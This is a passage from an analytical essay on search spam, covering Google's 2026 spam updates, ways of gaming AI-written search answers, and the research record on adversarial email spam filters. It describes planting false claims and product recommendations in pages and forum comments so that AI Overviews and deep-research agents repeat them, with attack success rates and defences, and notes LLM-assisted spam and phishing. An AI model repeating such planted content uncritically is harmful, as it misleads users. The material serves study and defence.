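It is unclear how much these updates affected link farms. Google called its updates of July 2021 and December 2022 "link spam updates", but none of the five in 2026 had links in its name. With the August release it published no list of targets and announced no new policies, according to PPC Land (2026), and after the September one it did not say which sites or how many searches were affected. Outsiders have to infer the targets from the sites that lose traffic. GSQi's cases from August involved mass-produced pages, some of them written with AI, and thin affiliate sites, which earn commissions on sales and add little of their own. A consultant sees only some of the sites that lost traffic, but these cases are what one would expect if links have become expensive to fake and text has become cheap to produce. In the same period, Google widened its rules to cover attempts to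 manipulate AI answers in search (Southern, 2026, *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*).

Innocent sites can also lose rank in an update. Just after the December release, Schwartz (2026) wrote in *Google December 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out* that it was aimed only at sites that spam, but that any update may cause collateral damage. Recovery is slow even for a site that changes its practices. *Google December 2026 Spam Update* (Stone, 2026) quotes Google's guidance that changes may help if its automated systems "learn over a period of months" that the site follows the rules. A shop wrongly demoted on 8 December could easily miss the whole Christmas season and part of the spring.

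Montti (2026), in *Google Announces December 2026 Spam Update*, reports that the update came with new guidance from Google explaining why some ranking losses cannot be reversed. If a page scored 147.5/N and 127.5/N of that came from links that have since been cancelled, its proper score is 20/N, and deleting the links won't raise it. A site owner who sees a drop therefore needs to know whether the site has lost score from cancelled links or is under a demotion that might lift. Stone advises comparing the site with Google's spam policies before changing anything.

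## Protecting search answers written by AI

For many questions, search engines now use a language model to write an answer from the text of several pages, with links to its sources. Google shows these answers above its ordinary results as AI Overviews and offers a conversational version called AI Mode. ChatGPT and Perplexity produce similar answers. Operators want the answers to be accurate and useful, but nobody can check every one by hand, so these systems also rely on proxies.

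Marketers call the work of getting content into these answers generative engine optimisation, or GEO. Some of it improves pages, and the rest is gaming. Gaming these answers can require far less infrastructure than a link farm, because a single passage of text is sometimes enough to influence an answer.

### How a system makes an answer

*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, breaks the process into stages. The system first decides whether to search the web. If it does, it retrieves candidate pages, ranks them and passes the top few, or passages from them, to a language model. The model then writes the answer and adds citations.

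Each stage uses its own proxy for reliability. Retrieval often uses an ordinary search engine, so it inherits that engine's ranking signals and any spam that got past them. Passage selection typically measures how closely a passage resembles the question. At the writing stage, a page's position in the material and how directly its text addresses the question both matter a great deal. Martinez describes an experiment by Wan and colleagues in which an explicit match with the question often influenced models more than scientific references or a neutral tone did.

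Hal Triedman, a Cornell researcher, says in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* that many systems in effect use similarity to the query as a substitute for accuracy. This works while people writing about a topic mostly mean to inform. But a sentence can resemble the query and still be false, and anyone who can guess the query can write such a sentence.

Readers also use a proxy, the citation, to judge an answer. Martinez cites a 2023 audit of four answer engines in which citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. Even when a citation fully supports a sentence, it shows only that the source contains the claim, and the source may be wrong.

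### One answer instead of ten links

Spammers in ordinary search wanted visits, but in AI-written answers they want to be mentioned, since few people click through to the sources. Lily Ray, a search consultant, cites a 2025 Pew study in which users clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in just 1% of visits. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that she told the BBC people used to get ten links and do some of their own research, whereas "AI just gives you one answer".

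That answer may also draw on sources that few searchers would have reached. In one audit in Martinez's survey, 53% of the domains that AI Overviews cited were missing from the ordinary top ten results, and 27% from the top hundred.

In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026), the BBC reporter Thomas Germain describes testing how little it takes to get a false claim into an AI answer. He published an article on his personal website with the made-up claim that he could eat more hot dogs than any other technology journalist. By the next day, according to Ticong, ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews were repeating it. Germain told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that the idea came from a tip about manipulating such tools.

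The test shows that one page can be enough, but a single case is little evidence of how often the trick works. Germain also chose a question that nobody else had written about, so his page was the best match by any measure of relevance and no other page contradicted it. Someone trying to plant a new answer for "best accounting software" would have to compete with hundreds of pages. The answers are also unstable. In the same audit, AI Overviews kept only 18% of their source pages over two months, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results, so a planted claim might disappear even if nobody caught it.

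The BBC found similar tactics used on questions about medical supplements and retirement finance. Some of these questions may have almost as few competing pages as Germain's, and a false answer could do real harm.

### Rewriting a page while rivals do the same

On contested questions, the evidence for generative engine optimization (GEO) is much weaker than its marketing suggests. Aggarwal and colleagues, who named the practice, gave a language model the top five Google results for a question and rewrote one of them. Adding quotations raised that page's share of the answer, with earlier text counting more, from 19.3% to 27.2%. Martinez notes that people often recast this relative gain of about 41% as a promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT, but the experiment assumed that the page was already among the five results.

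*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested such rewrites on about 1,900 queries in six domains, from retail products to news, measuring whether the model cited a page earlier after the rewrite. Only 3 of 54 combinations of method and domain gave a significant improvement, all of them in retail or video games, and with a second model none did. The best rewrite moved a retail product up by 0.36 places on average, while putting the unedited product first in the material given to the model moved it up by 2.77. Conventional ranking therefore still matters a lot, as do the defences that protect it.

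Rewriting a page to get it cited more can make it appear in fewer answers. Suppose a system searches the web 80% of the time, retrieves a page in 30% of those searches, and cites it half the times it retrieves it. The page then appears in 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 12%, of answers. If a rewrite raises the citation rate to 70% but lowers retrieval to 20%, the page appears in 11.2%. Martinez reports a similar result from SAGEO Arena, a test with 171,003 documents that included the retrieval stage. Optimising only the body text of pages made the system cite them about 6% less often.

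The average gain from rewriting a page also shrinks as more of the competing pages are rewritten. Puerto and colleagues found that it fell steadily towards zero. In *Beyond the Vacuum*, Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on pages that are not rewritten. With five pages and no rewriting, each gets about 20% of the answer. Averaged over cases in which none to four of its rivals had been rewritten, an unedited page's share fell to 18.0% with one model and 19.2% with another. When all four rivals had been rewritten, even a page that used one of the standard rewrites got a smaller share than it would have if no page had been rewritten. Hennessy and Goodhart describe a similar economy, in which manipulation benefits nobody.

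Readers may lose too. Sourirajan and colleagues at the bank Capital One trained a model to choose rewrites based on what rival pages contain. It raised a page's share to 32.6%, the highest of any method they tried, but the score for faithfulness to the original source fell from 8.29 to 4.90. They argue that this score can't distinguish inventions from true additions, and their instructions forbade inventing sources or figures. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show how much of the added material was true, so an operator can't assume that it was.

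Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, ask whether this competition ever settles down. In their model each publisher wants credit in the answer but dislikes moving away from what it originally wrote:

publisher's gain = share of credit − λ × distance from its original page

λ is how much the publisher minds changing its content. The answer is partly an average of the pages it draws on, so when a publisher moves its page closer to the answer, the answer moves too. Dekel and colleagues prove that if all the credit goes to the page closest to the answer, there are cases with no stable outcome, because some publisher can always gain by rewriting again. Sharing the credit more smoothly usually led to a stable outcome in their simulations, though only a narrow family of linear rules guaranteed one. But stable outcomes were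 sometimes much worse for readers and publishers. If the model is roughly right, the fact that publishers have stopped rewriting isn't a sign that the answers are good.

### Firms that rank themselves first

The most popular GEO tactic has probably been the self-promotional list, in which a firm publishes an article on the best products in its field and ranks its own first. Before AI search, few firms wanted to show human readers anything so biased, so such pages had little competition. Lily Ray (2026), in *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, collected 184 of these lists from 146 software brands and found that their number rose sharply in 2025.

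Ray then used a marketing database to look up Google's AI Overviews for 100 "best software" queries on 15 April, 15 May and 8 June 2026. Eighty of the queries produced an AI Overview. The answers cited self-promotional lists 323 times. In 224 of those cases (69%), they did not recommend the firm that wrote the list, and often recommended its rivals instead. For "best project management software", Google cited lists by Wrike, Paymo, Celoxis and Kanbanchi, but recommended Asana, Monday, ClickUp and Notion, all of which those lists had mentioned.

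Ray concludes that Google has separated what it cites from what it recommends, and that a firm's list may now count as a vote for its competitors. The comparison can't establish either claim. It has no figure from before April and no separate results for the three dates, so it doesn't show that anything changed. The rivals were mostly market leaders with many links and mentions elsewhere, and would probably have appeared in the answers anyway. Testing whether the lists helped them would require comparing answers to the same question with and without the list among the sources. In the other 99 cases, Google did recommend the firm. That could make the article worth writing, although Ray found that the firms that succeeded tended to be well known already.

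Discounting self-praise would still be a sensible fix. A firm can call itself the best just as easily when its product is bad as when it is good, so the claim carries almost no information. Naming a strong rival is better evidence because it goes against the firm's interest. But firms that realize this can start listing only obscure rivals, or arrange for the praise to come from somewhere else.

### Recommendations planted on other people's pages

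Forums and wikis are an obvious place for such praise, because anyone can write on them and AI systems often use them. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, measured the effect of a planted comment on deep-research agents, which run many searches for one question and write a report from the results. Different questions on the same topic kept leading the agents to the same few pages. Text on one of those pages can therefore affect many reports, and its author doesn't need to know how anyone will phrase the question.

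The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source agents that used GPT-4o-mini as their language model. A program intercepted the search results and edited the excerpt from one frequently retrieved page, adding about 13 words that recommended an invented product or service, so nothing was published on the live web.

| Agent | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Of those, runs that named the invention | Share of all runs that named it |
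|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The widely reported range of 38% to 51%, from the middle column, covers only the runs that retrieved the altered page, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all generated reports. Over all runs, the range is 22% to 37%. When an agent didn't retrieve the page, its report never named the invention, so the baseline is zero.

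Parts of the design favour the attacker. Zhang and colleagues chose the target pages from the agents' search records, which an outsider wouldn't have. They added the words directly to the search excerpt, whereas on the live web a search engine selects which part of a page to show. They also assumed that no moderator would delete the comment. In a harder version of the test, they put about 130 words at the end of full Reddit threads, on up to three pages per topic. These words made up less than 4% of the text the agent retrieved, but the invention still appeared in 18% to 31% of all runs.

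Results varied a lot by topic. Among runs that retrieved the altered page, 45% to 100% of reports included an invented roadside assistance firm, depending on the agent, and 0% to 30% included an invented cryptocurrency. For weight-loss supplements, the agents never retrieved the altered page. In a later test with a more varied set of 460 supplement questions adapted from Reddit posts, 10% of the reports named a compound that doesn't exist.

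Nobody knows how well this carries over to the commercial agents. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and a stronger model might be less likely to recommend an unknown name. Testing commercial products would have meant publishing false recommendations where real people could find them, so Zhang and colleagues only counted citations. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI's equivalent, which suggests that exposure differs widely between products.

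### What the defences cost

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no defence they examined stops the attack without making the reports worse. Their measurements support this conclusion less strongly than its wording suggests.

The simplest defence is to block user-generated sites. Blocking eight such sites reduced the number of sources Co-STORM used per question from 12.5 to 10.2, but an automated judge's average score for the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues reply that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes and would not reflect the loss of first-hand experience. They may be right, especially for questions about restaurants or how to cancel a contract. For questions about medicines or pensions, an operator could reasonably accept that loss. Blocking also misses any open site that isn't on the list.

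A language model could also screen each excerpt for signs of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues estimated that this would increase model calls by 7% to 11% if it covered only user-generated pages, and by 33% to 61% if it covered everything. They did not measure how many planted passages it would catch or how many legitimate ones it would discard.

Filters that look for unnatural text failed in testing. They work against attacks that use garbled strings of words, but the planted passages were more fluent than real comments, so a filter that removed the least fluent text would have removed honest users' comments first.

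Checking the finished report did no better. Reports with a planted recommendation closely resembled clean reports on the same question, more so than clean reports on related questions resembled one another. The comparison with related questions is loose, since different questions naturally get different answers. But a planted recommendation is still hard to detect, because one extra name in a list of restaurants barely changes the report.

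Comparing sources looks more promising. Martinez describes GRADA, a method that reorders retrieved documents by how they relate to each other. It cut the success of some attacks by up to about 80%, with little loss of accuracy. A simpler version would be to name a product only if at least two independent sources recommend it. Suppose a planted comment has a 30% chance of surviving moderation and reaching the model. Two comments would both get through only 9% of the time, and an adversary would need to plant four to match or beat the original 30% chance. The extra comments would also give moderators more to notice. This rule would hurt honest newcomers, since a good restaurant that opened last month may have only one review.

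### Google's rule and somebody else's page

On 15 May 2026 Google changed the opening of its spam policies so that the definition of spam includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", alongside attempts to make content rank highly. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* treated the change as a confirmation of existing rules. Google called it a clarification in its changelog, which PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) quotes. If so, the rule was already in force and did not stop AI Overviews from repeating Germain's claim.

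The rule doesn't forbid all GEO. On the same day, Google (2026) announced a guide to optimising websites for its AI features, which recommends unique, valuable content and corrects some misconceptions about GEO. Southern points out that nobody outside Google knows where the company draws the line between earning a mention and engineering one. Martinez proposes four tests that would help: the facts must stay true, the evidence must be open to checking, the text must not contain hidden instructions to the model, and the author must disclose any commercial interest and treat competitors fairly. A firm that posts praise of itself under a false name fails the last test even if the praise is accurate.

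The rule is easiest to enforce when the manipulation is on the adversary's own site, because Google can demote that site. Ray believes Google had already begun doing this in January 2026, when dozens of sites with many self-promotional lists lost search traffic. Those sites often had large numbers of AI-generated pages too, so the lists may not have been the cause.

When someone plants a comment on a forum, the site that Google could punish belongs to somebody else. Demoting a whole forum for one comment would remove thousands of honest discussions. Google's policy on third-party content that exploits a site's reputation explicitly leaves out forums and comment sections. Its link spam policy does cover forum comments with optimised links, but a planted recommendation doesn't need a link, so it may contain nothing that can be traced to whoever benefits. Google could punish the firm that the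 comment praises, but rivals could then plant clumsy praise to get that firm punished, which would be a new form of negative SEO.

Google's remaining option is to cancel the comment's influence, which it can do without proving who wrote it. It controls which pages its system retrieves, how much weight a lone comment gets, and whether user-generated text counts on medical or financial questions. The policy wording adds little to those powers. According to Southern, Google has not said whether it will enforce the rule through a dedicated update, SpamBrain or manual reviews.

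For now, volunteers do much of the work. Triedman argues that AI search systems leave the moderators of sites like Reddit and Wikipedia to decide what can be trusted, just as marketers put more pressure on those sites. The moderators of Reddit's r/biohackers banned all discussion of peptides because they couldn't keep up with the disguised advertising. Reddit told 404 Media that it has spent 20 years detecting manipulated content and will ask suspicious automated accounts to prove that they are human. But Tingwei Zhang, one of the Cornell researchers, doubts that moderators can tell a planted restaurant tip from a real one, and they can hardly ban restaurant recommendations. Zhang thinks AI companies are more responsible for solving the problem. They have some reason to try, since a German court has ruled that Google can be liable for what its AI Overviews show.

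## Training a spam filter against senders who adapt

Spammers were adapting to filters long before anyone wrote pages for AI answers, and researchers have measured the contest over spam more closely. A spammer has to clear a pass mark, like the entrants to the platform in the earlier example. The main experiments date from 2004 to 2014 and used filters that judged messages mostly by their words. Large providers now use much more than the words, largely because of the weaknesses those experiments exposed.

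### A score made of word weights

The standard filter of the early 2000s was naive Bayes. It counts how often each word occurs in past spam and in past wanted mail, and turns the two figures into a weight:

weight = ln(share of spam with the word / share of wanted mail with the word)

A word with a weight of +2 is about 7.4 times as common in spam as in wanted mail, and one with a weight of −0.5 is about 1.6 times as common in wanted mail as in spam. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message, plus a term for the overall proportion of spam (zero if half of all mail is spam), and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. The method is called "naive" because adding the weights treats every word as independent evidence.

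If the threshold is 0, the filter blocks any message that is more likely to be spam than not. A message with three suspicious words at +2 each scores 6, which means odds of about 400 to 1 that it is spam. The spammer keeps the same sales pitch and adds twelve ordinary words at −0.5 each, which lowers the score to 0, so the filter delivers the message.

### What retraining costs

The obvious response is to retrain the filter on recent mail, including the padded spam. Suppose one of the twelve words, "meeting", occurs in 10% of wanted mail and about 6% of spam, so its weight is −0.5. If spammers then pad a tenth of all spam with the twelve words, "meeting" will occur in about 15% of spam, and retraining will raise its weight to +0.44. If the other eleven words started with the same frequencies, the padded message will score 6 + 12 × 0.44, or about 11, and the filter will block it easily.

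Retraining also makes the filter block some wanted mail. An email from a club treasurer with one suspicious word and six of the twelve ordinary words that spammers add as padding used to score −1 and now scores 4.6. Raising the threshold to 5 would let the treasurer's email through, but also unpadded spam with two suspicious words, which scores 4. Naive Bayes makes the loss worse than necessary because it counts the twelve padding words as separate pieces of evidence, even though spammers add them as a block.

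Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes two tests in which researchers trained a filter on spam padded with common words. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in the other. The researchers suggested ignoring common words or moving their weights towards zero. This makes padding less effective, but it also removes some of the evidence the filter uses to recognise wanted mail.

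### The sender's cheapest disguise and the filter's reply

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues tried to replace this cycle of repairs with a calculation, treating filtering as a game in which both sides have costs.

The filter's costs set the threshold. In their experiments a correct decision is worth 1, delivering a spam message costs 1, and blocking a wanted message costs 10, 100 or 1,000. With a cost of 10, blocking pays only when a message is at least 5.5 times as likely to be spam as not, which is a score of 1.7. With a cost of 1,000 the threshold rises to 6.2, and the three-word message from the example gets through without any padding. (The model also includes a cost for measuring each feature of a message, but for email this is close to zero.)

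Each change to a message lowers the sender's utility, and delivery raises it. In the experiments, delivery adds 20 and each added word subtracts 1. With the threshold at 1.7, the sender in the example needs nine ordinary words to bring the score from 6 down to 1.5, for a net gain of 11. Dalvi and colleagues use the term *minimum cost camouflage* for the set of changes that gets a message through with the smallest loss of utility. The sender makes those changes if the loss is smaller than the gain from delivery, and otherwise sends the original. Finding this set is NP-hard in general, though a good approximation is quick to compute. When the sender can only add words and each subtracts the same amount, the solution is to add them in order of weight, starting with the most negative, until the message gets through.

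The filter can run the same calculation, and it uses the result to revise its estimate of how often spam looks like the message in front of it:

P(x′ | spam, after disguise) = the sum of P(x | spam) over every original x that the sender would turn into x′

The sum includes x′ itself if the sender would have sent it unchanged. Few spammers would start with a message containing three suspicious words and exactly nine very ordinary ones, but many different originals become that message once their senders disguise them, so its revised probability is much higher. The probability for wanted mail stays the same, because its senders have no reason to disguise it.

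Dalvi and colleagues tested this on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 wanted messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. These are the results when blocking a wanted message costs 10:

| What the sender does | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Wanted mail it blocked | Spam missed by the adjusted filter | Wanted mail it blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | 2 | not reported | not reported |
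| Adds up to 20 words | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Adds words totalling up to 200 characters | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| Swaps up to 20 words for synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

When the sender added words, every spam message got past the ordinary filter. The adjusted filter missed only as much spam as the ordinary filter had before the sender changed anything, and it blocked no wanted mail. Swapping in synonyms was harder for the sender, since many words have few synonyms, but the adjusted filter also recovered less of the loss. Messages from a linguistics list are probably easier to tell from spam than those in an ordinary inbox, so the absolute numbers matter less than the changes.

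### Why full knowledge matters

The calculation assumes the sender knows every weight in the filter and the filter's operator knows the sender's costs. It also assumes the sender doesn't know the filter has been adjusted. Dalvi and colleagues concede that complete knowledge is unlikely in practice, but think each side can make a rough guess about the other. Lowd and Meek call the assumption of a perfectly informed sender unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* (2005).

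The adjusted filter relies heavily on the assumption that spammers are fully informed. Such a spammer would disguise any message that the original filter would block, if an easy disguise were available. If such a message arrives undisguised, the formula therefore gives it a zero chance of being spam, and the filter delivers it. This is how the adjusted filter avoided blocking wanted mail in the tests, but it would also let in spam from senders too lazy or ignorant to disguise it. A real operator would have to assume that some spammers adapt and others don't.

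Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game over repeated rounds, training each new filter on the previous round. The added-words game never reached a stable state. Spammers added the words with the most negative weights, and retraining made the filter treat those words as signs of spam. Spammers then dropped them, and the next retraining reversed the change. When blocking wanted mail was penalized most heavily, the filter's performance alternated between two levels.

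### How many ordinary words a spammer needs

A spammer who doesn't know the weights can still guess them. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how good the guesses need to be, using 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or wanted, and 10,000 more from the first week of May 2004 as a test. They compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but chooses them to separate the two kinds of mail as well as possible. For each way of choosing words, they estimated how many it would take to get a typical blocked message through:

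| How the spammer chooses words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | makes things worse | makes things worse |
| The most frequent words in English | 898 | 845 |
| Words frequent in ordinary English but rare in spam | 112 | 149 |
| Quick search with test messages | 59 | 20 |
| Thorough search with test messages | 29 | 9 |

(Where several collections of English were available, the table uses the one that worked best.)

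Adding random words to spam failed to get it past the filter because so many spammers had already used them that the words had become a sign of spam. But a spammer with a collection of old news stories and spam could find about 110 words that make a message look legitimate, without sending any test messages. By sending a few thousand test messages, a spammer can learn much of a hidden filter's behaviour and get by with even fewer words.

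Before the attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but it was easier to defeat with test messages because it gave a few words very large weights. This fits Hennessy and Goodhart's model of faked features. Lowd and Meek trained a second version with smaller weights. It took 60% to 100% more words to defeat, but was still weaker than naive Bayes.

They then tested retraining. Padding cut the amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked by 63% with the quick word list and 87% with the thorough one. It cut the amount that the maximum entropy filter blocked by more than 99% with either list. After retraining on padded examples, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. The result is encouraging, but the spammers in the test kept using the same word lists. Both filters also ran at a setting that blocked 10% of wanted mail. Users' labelling errors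 accounted for some of that 10%, but no provider could accept a rate close to that.

### Attacks on the training mail

Retraining gives senders a second way to attack the filter, because they write part of the mail it learns from. Ordinary padding damages the filter's weights by accident, and in 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed how much damage a deliberate attack could do. They sent SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads, messages that contained tens of thousands of ordinary words. The filter's owner correctly labels these messages as spam. At the next retraining, the filter raises the weight of every word in them and starts to mistake wanted mail for spam.

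Attack messages built from 90,000 common words from online newsgroups caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of wanted mail when they made up 1% of the training mail. Most people would switch off a filter with that error rate, which would help the spammer. The 1% figure somewhat understates the attack's size because it counts messages rather than words. When the attack messages were 2% of the mail, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other messages together, so an operator who checked message length would notice them immediately. Nelson and colleagues say an attacker could adapt to such a check, but they did not test an attack that did so.

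A narrower attack needs far fewer words. For example, a contractor who wants to keep a competitor's bid from reaching a client could send the client spam containing the names of the competitor's company, products and staff, so that the filter learns to associate those names with spam. In a test with 20 target messages, an attacker who guessed 30% of a target's words changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. The attacker sent 300 messages to an inbox of 5,000.

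Nelson and colleagues tried two defences. One trains small filters with and without each new message and discards the message if it adds too many errors on a small set of wanted mail. Each mass attack message added at least 6.8 errors, while no ordinary spam message added more than 4.4, so a cut-off between the two caught every attack message and rejected none of the 120 ordinary ones. This defence didn't work against the narrow attack, which affects only a message that hasn't arrived yet. The other defence resets the filter's thresholds after each retraining. That kept wanted mail out of the spam folder, but the filter then marked almost all spam as "unsure", which left the user to sort it.

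### Words the filter has dropped

Spam filters rarely use every word they have seen. Dropping the less informative words speeds up training and usually makes a filter more accurate on new mail, because rare words produce chance patterns. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) found that this standard practice can help spammers.

Suppose a filter gives "money" a weight of 2 and "cash" a weight of 1.8. Most spam that contains one also contains the other, so an operator can drop "cash" and lose almost no accuracy on past mail. A spammer who then replaces "money" with "cash" lowers the message's score by 2. If the operator had kept both words, the swap would have lowered it by only 0.2. Misspellings work the same way. A reader understands "claerance" as "clearance", but a filter that has never seen the misspelling gives it no weight.

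Li and Vorobeychik trained four kinds of filter on Enron emails, varying the number of words the filters used to classify mail from 5 to 1,000. They then simulated a spammer who could replace words with substitutes. The number of words that gave the fewest errors was generally higher with the spammer than without. An operator who chooses the number by testing on past mail will therefore tend to choose too few.

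One remedy is to group interchangeable words and count each group as a single feature, so that a spammer gains nothing by replacing "money" with "cash". This often did better on the Enron emails than earlier methods designed for adversaries, but did comparatively badly on Ling-Spam. Grouping can also merge unrelated words. For example, a rule that allows any two letters to change would treat "cash" and "cats" as the same word.

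### Retraining or solving in advance

Lowd and Meek knew of no effective remedy except frequent retraining. Li and Vorobeychik call it a "weak solution", because spammers find new disguises quickly, while people have to label many messages before the filter can learn from them. Retraining works as long as it is faster than the search for new words, which Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" it is. Suppose a spammer needs a week to find a new word list. If the operator retrains every night, padded spam gets through about one day in seven, but with weekly retraining the spammer always has a list that works.

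Li and Vorobeychik instead choose the weights after working out how senders will respond to them. Their method starts with a set of possible disguises and finds the weights that give the fewest errors against them. It then computes the best new disguises against those weights, adds them to the set and solves again, until it finds no new ones. To keep the computation manageable, they grouped the spam and used 100 typical messages to represent it. The resulting filter beat every alternative in all their tests, and it used more words when the simulated spammer was stronger.

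The simulated spammer in those tests searched for disguises in the same way as the one the filter had prepared for, so the comparison makes the method look better than it is. The filter's calculation would not account for a sender with an unforeseen trick, such as putting the text in an image. A rough guess about the sender may be good enough, as it was in Hardt and colleagues' test on review spam. But retraining doesn't require a guess, because it responds to whatever arrives, including text in images.

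Retraining on recent mail and training on simulated disguises fail in different circumstances, and an operator can combine them by adding simulated disguises to the recent mail. An operator can also switch between several filters at random. Either way, someone has to check the labels before training. Providers rely on users' reports, which are incomplete because people can report spam they see in their inbox but seldom notice when a wanted message never reached it.

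### Who sent the message

All of these filters share a weakness, which is that senders can change their wording with almost no effort. Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, show how much the rest of a message can help a filter. They used GPT-3.5, already an old language model, to make spam sound less aggressive, then ran the reworded messages through SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter. They tested the messages with their original headers, which record technical details such as the message's route, and again with nearly all of those headers removed.

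SpamAssassin let through 73.7% of the reworded messages without their headers and 9.4% with them. Swapping individual suspicious words for milder ones from a list got at most 0.4% through, with or without headers, so the model's ability to rewrite whole sentences made a real difference. But the 73.7% comes from only 137 messages, because Josten and Weis tested only spam that SpamAssassin had caught, and without headers it had missed 91% before any rewording. Their collection was also almost 20 years old. The results are stronger evidence for using headers than for any particular success rate, though a real spammer could try to clean up the headers too.

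Some facts about the sender are much harder to fake. Three standards let a provider check whether a message really comes from the domain it names:

- SPF is a public list of the servers that may send mail for a domain.
- DKIM is a digital signature showing that the domain takes responsibility for the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since.
- DMARC ties these checks to the address that the reader sees, and tells the receiving provider what to do with mail that fails.

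Authentication is useful mainly because it gives the provider a reliable name to attach a reputation to. It doesn't show that a message is wanted, and a spammer can set it up for a newly bought domain. The rewording in Josten and Weis's test cost 0.17 cents per message, so a spammer who sends each version to a thousand people pays 0.00017 cents per recipient. If a domain costs $10 and the provider blocks it after 2,000 messages, the spammer pays half a cent per recipient for the domain, about 3,000 times as much. A domain with a long record of wanted mail is even harder to replace, because its owner has to spend months sending mail that people want.

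Large providers now require bulk senders to authenticate their mail. Gmail and Yahoo have done so since 2024. *Bulk Sender Rules in Late 2026* (Satish M, 2026) reports that since November 2025 Gmail has been increasingly rejecting mail that breaks its rules. Outlook.com has applied a similar rule since 5 May 2025 to domains that send more than 5,000 emails a day, according to Microsoft's *Announcements* page.

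These rules can also block wanted mail. For about 65 hours in November 2026, Outlook.com and Hotmail refused some mail from business domains. In *Hotmail spent a weekend refusing mail from domains without DMARC*, Heaton (2026) reports that independent tests identified a missing DMARC record as the trigger, and that Microsoft blamed a faulty update to its spam rules and reversed it. Senders got an error message full of acronyms, but the intended recipients got no notice that mail had been refused.

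A filter can also rely almost entirely on a sender's reputation instead of judging the text. From 8 September 2026, American political committees that pass identity and security checks could avoid Gmail's usual spam filtering if their spam rate stayed below 0.3% (Horne, 2026, *Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political fundraising emails*). Rewording its emails won't help a committee whose readers keep reporting them. But the spam rate is also a proxy, and a committee can lower it without making its mail more welcome. If 40 of a committee's 10,000 recipients report its mail, the rate is 0.4%. Adding 5,000 people who never report anything lowers the rate to 0.27%.

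### Spam written by language models

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that language models were writing 51% of spam by April 2025. Barracuda, a security company, worked with university researchers who ran an AI-text detector on several years of malicious mail. They assumed that people had written all the mail from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and used it to measure the detector's false-positive rate. The 51% figure covers only spam that Barracuda caught, so the share among the spam it missed could be higher or lower.

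So far, spammers seem to have used the models to change their wording more than their methods. The study's lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly use AI to remove typos and grammatical errors. That is still a substantial change for filters, because clumsy language used to be good evidence of spam. Easy rewording also lets a spammer send every recipient a different text. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of scam text messages that people had posted on Reddit, found that more than 95% resembled other scams in meaning but not in sentence structure. A filter that looks for repeated phrases would miss most of those resemblances.

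The larger change may be in phishing, where a message tricks the reader into giving away a password or money. Tailoring a message to one person used to take a skilled writer. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), 54% of recipients clicked the link in fully automated messages, the same share as for messages by human experts. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* tested tailoring on 7,700 people. A program searched the web for each person's email address and wrote a message from what it found. The click rate was almost three times that of generic phishing.

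Companies that run the models can refuse to help. GPT-3.5 refused 20% to 25% of Josten and Weis's rewording requests, and the newer GPT-4o refused nearly 95%. Refusals don't stop everyone. In June 2026 Google sued a suspected Chinese cybercrime group, accusing it of using Google's Gemini model to help build spam messages (Claims Journal, *Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says*, 2026). A spammer can also download a model and run it privately.

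### What providers do with language models

Filters now use the same technology to counter some of the old tricks. Gmail's RETVec converts text into numbers in a way that tolerates typos and look-alike characters. 9to5Google lists both among spammers' usual methods, along with invisible characters and keyword stuffing. Google says RETVec raised its spam detection rate by 38% and reduced false alarms, according to TechRadar's *Google unveils new next generation security system to keep your Gmail account safe*.

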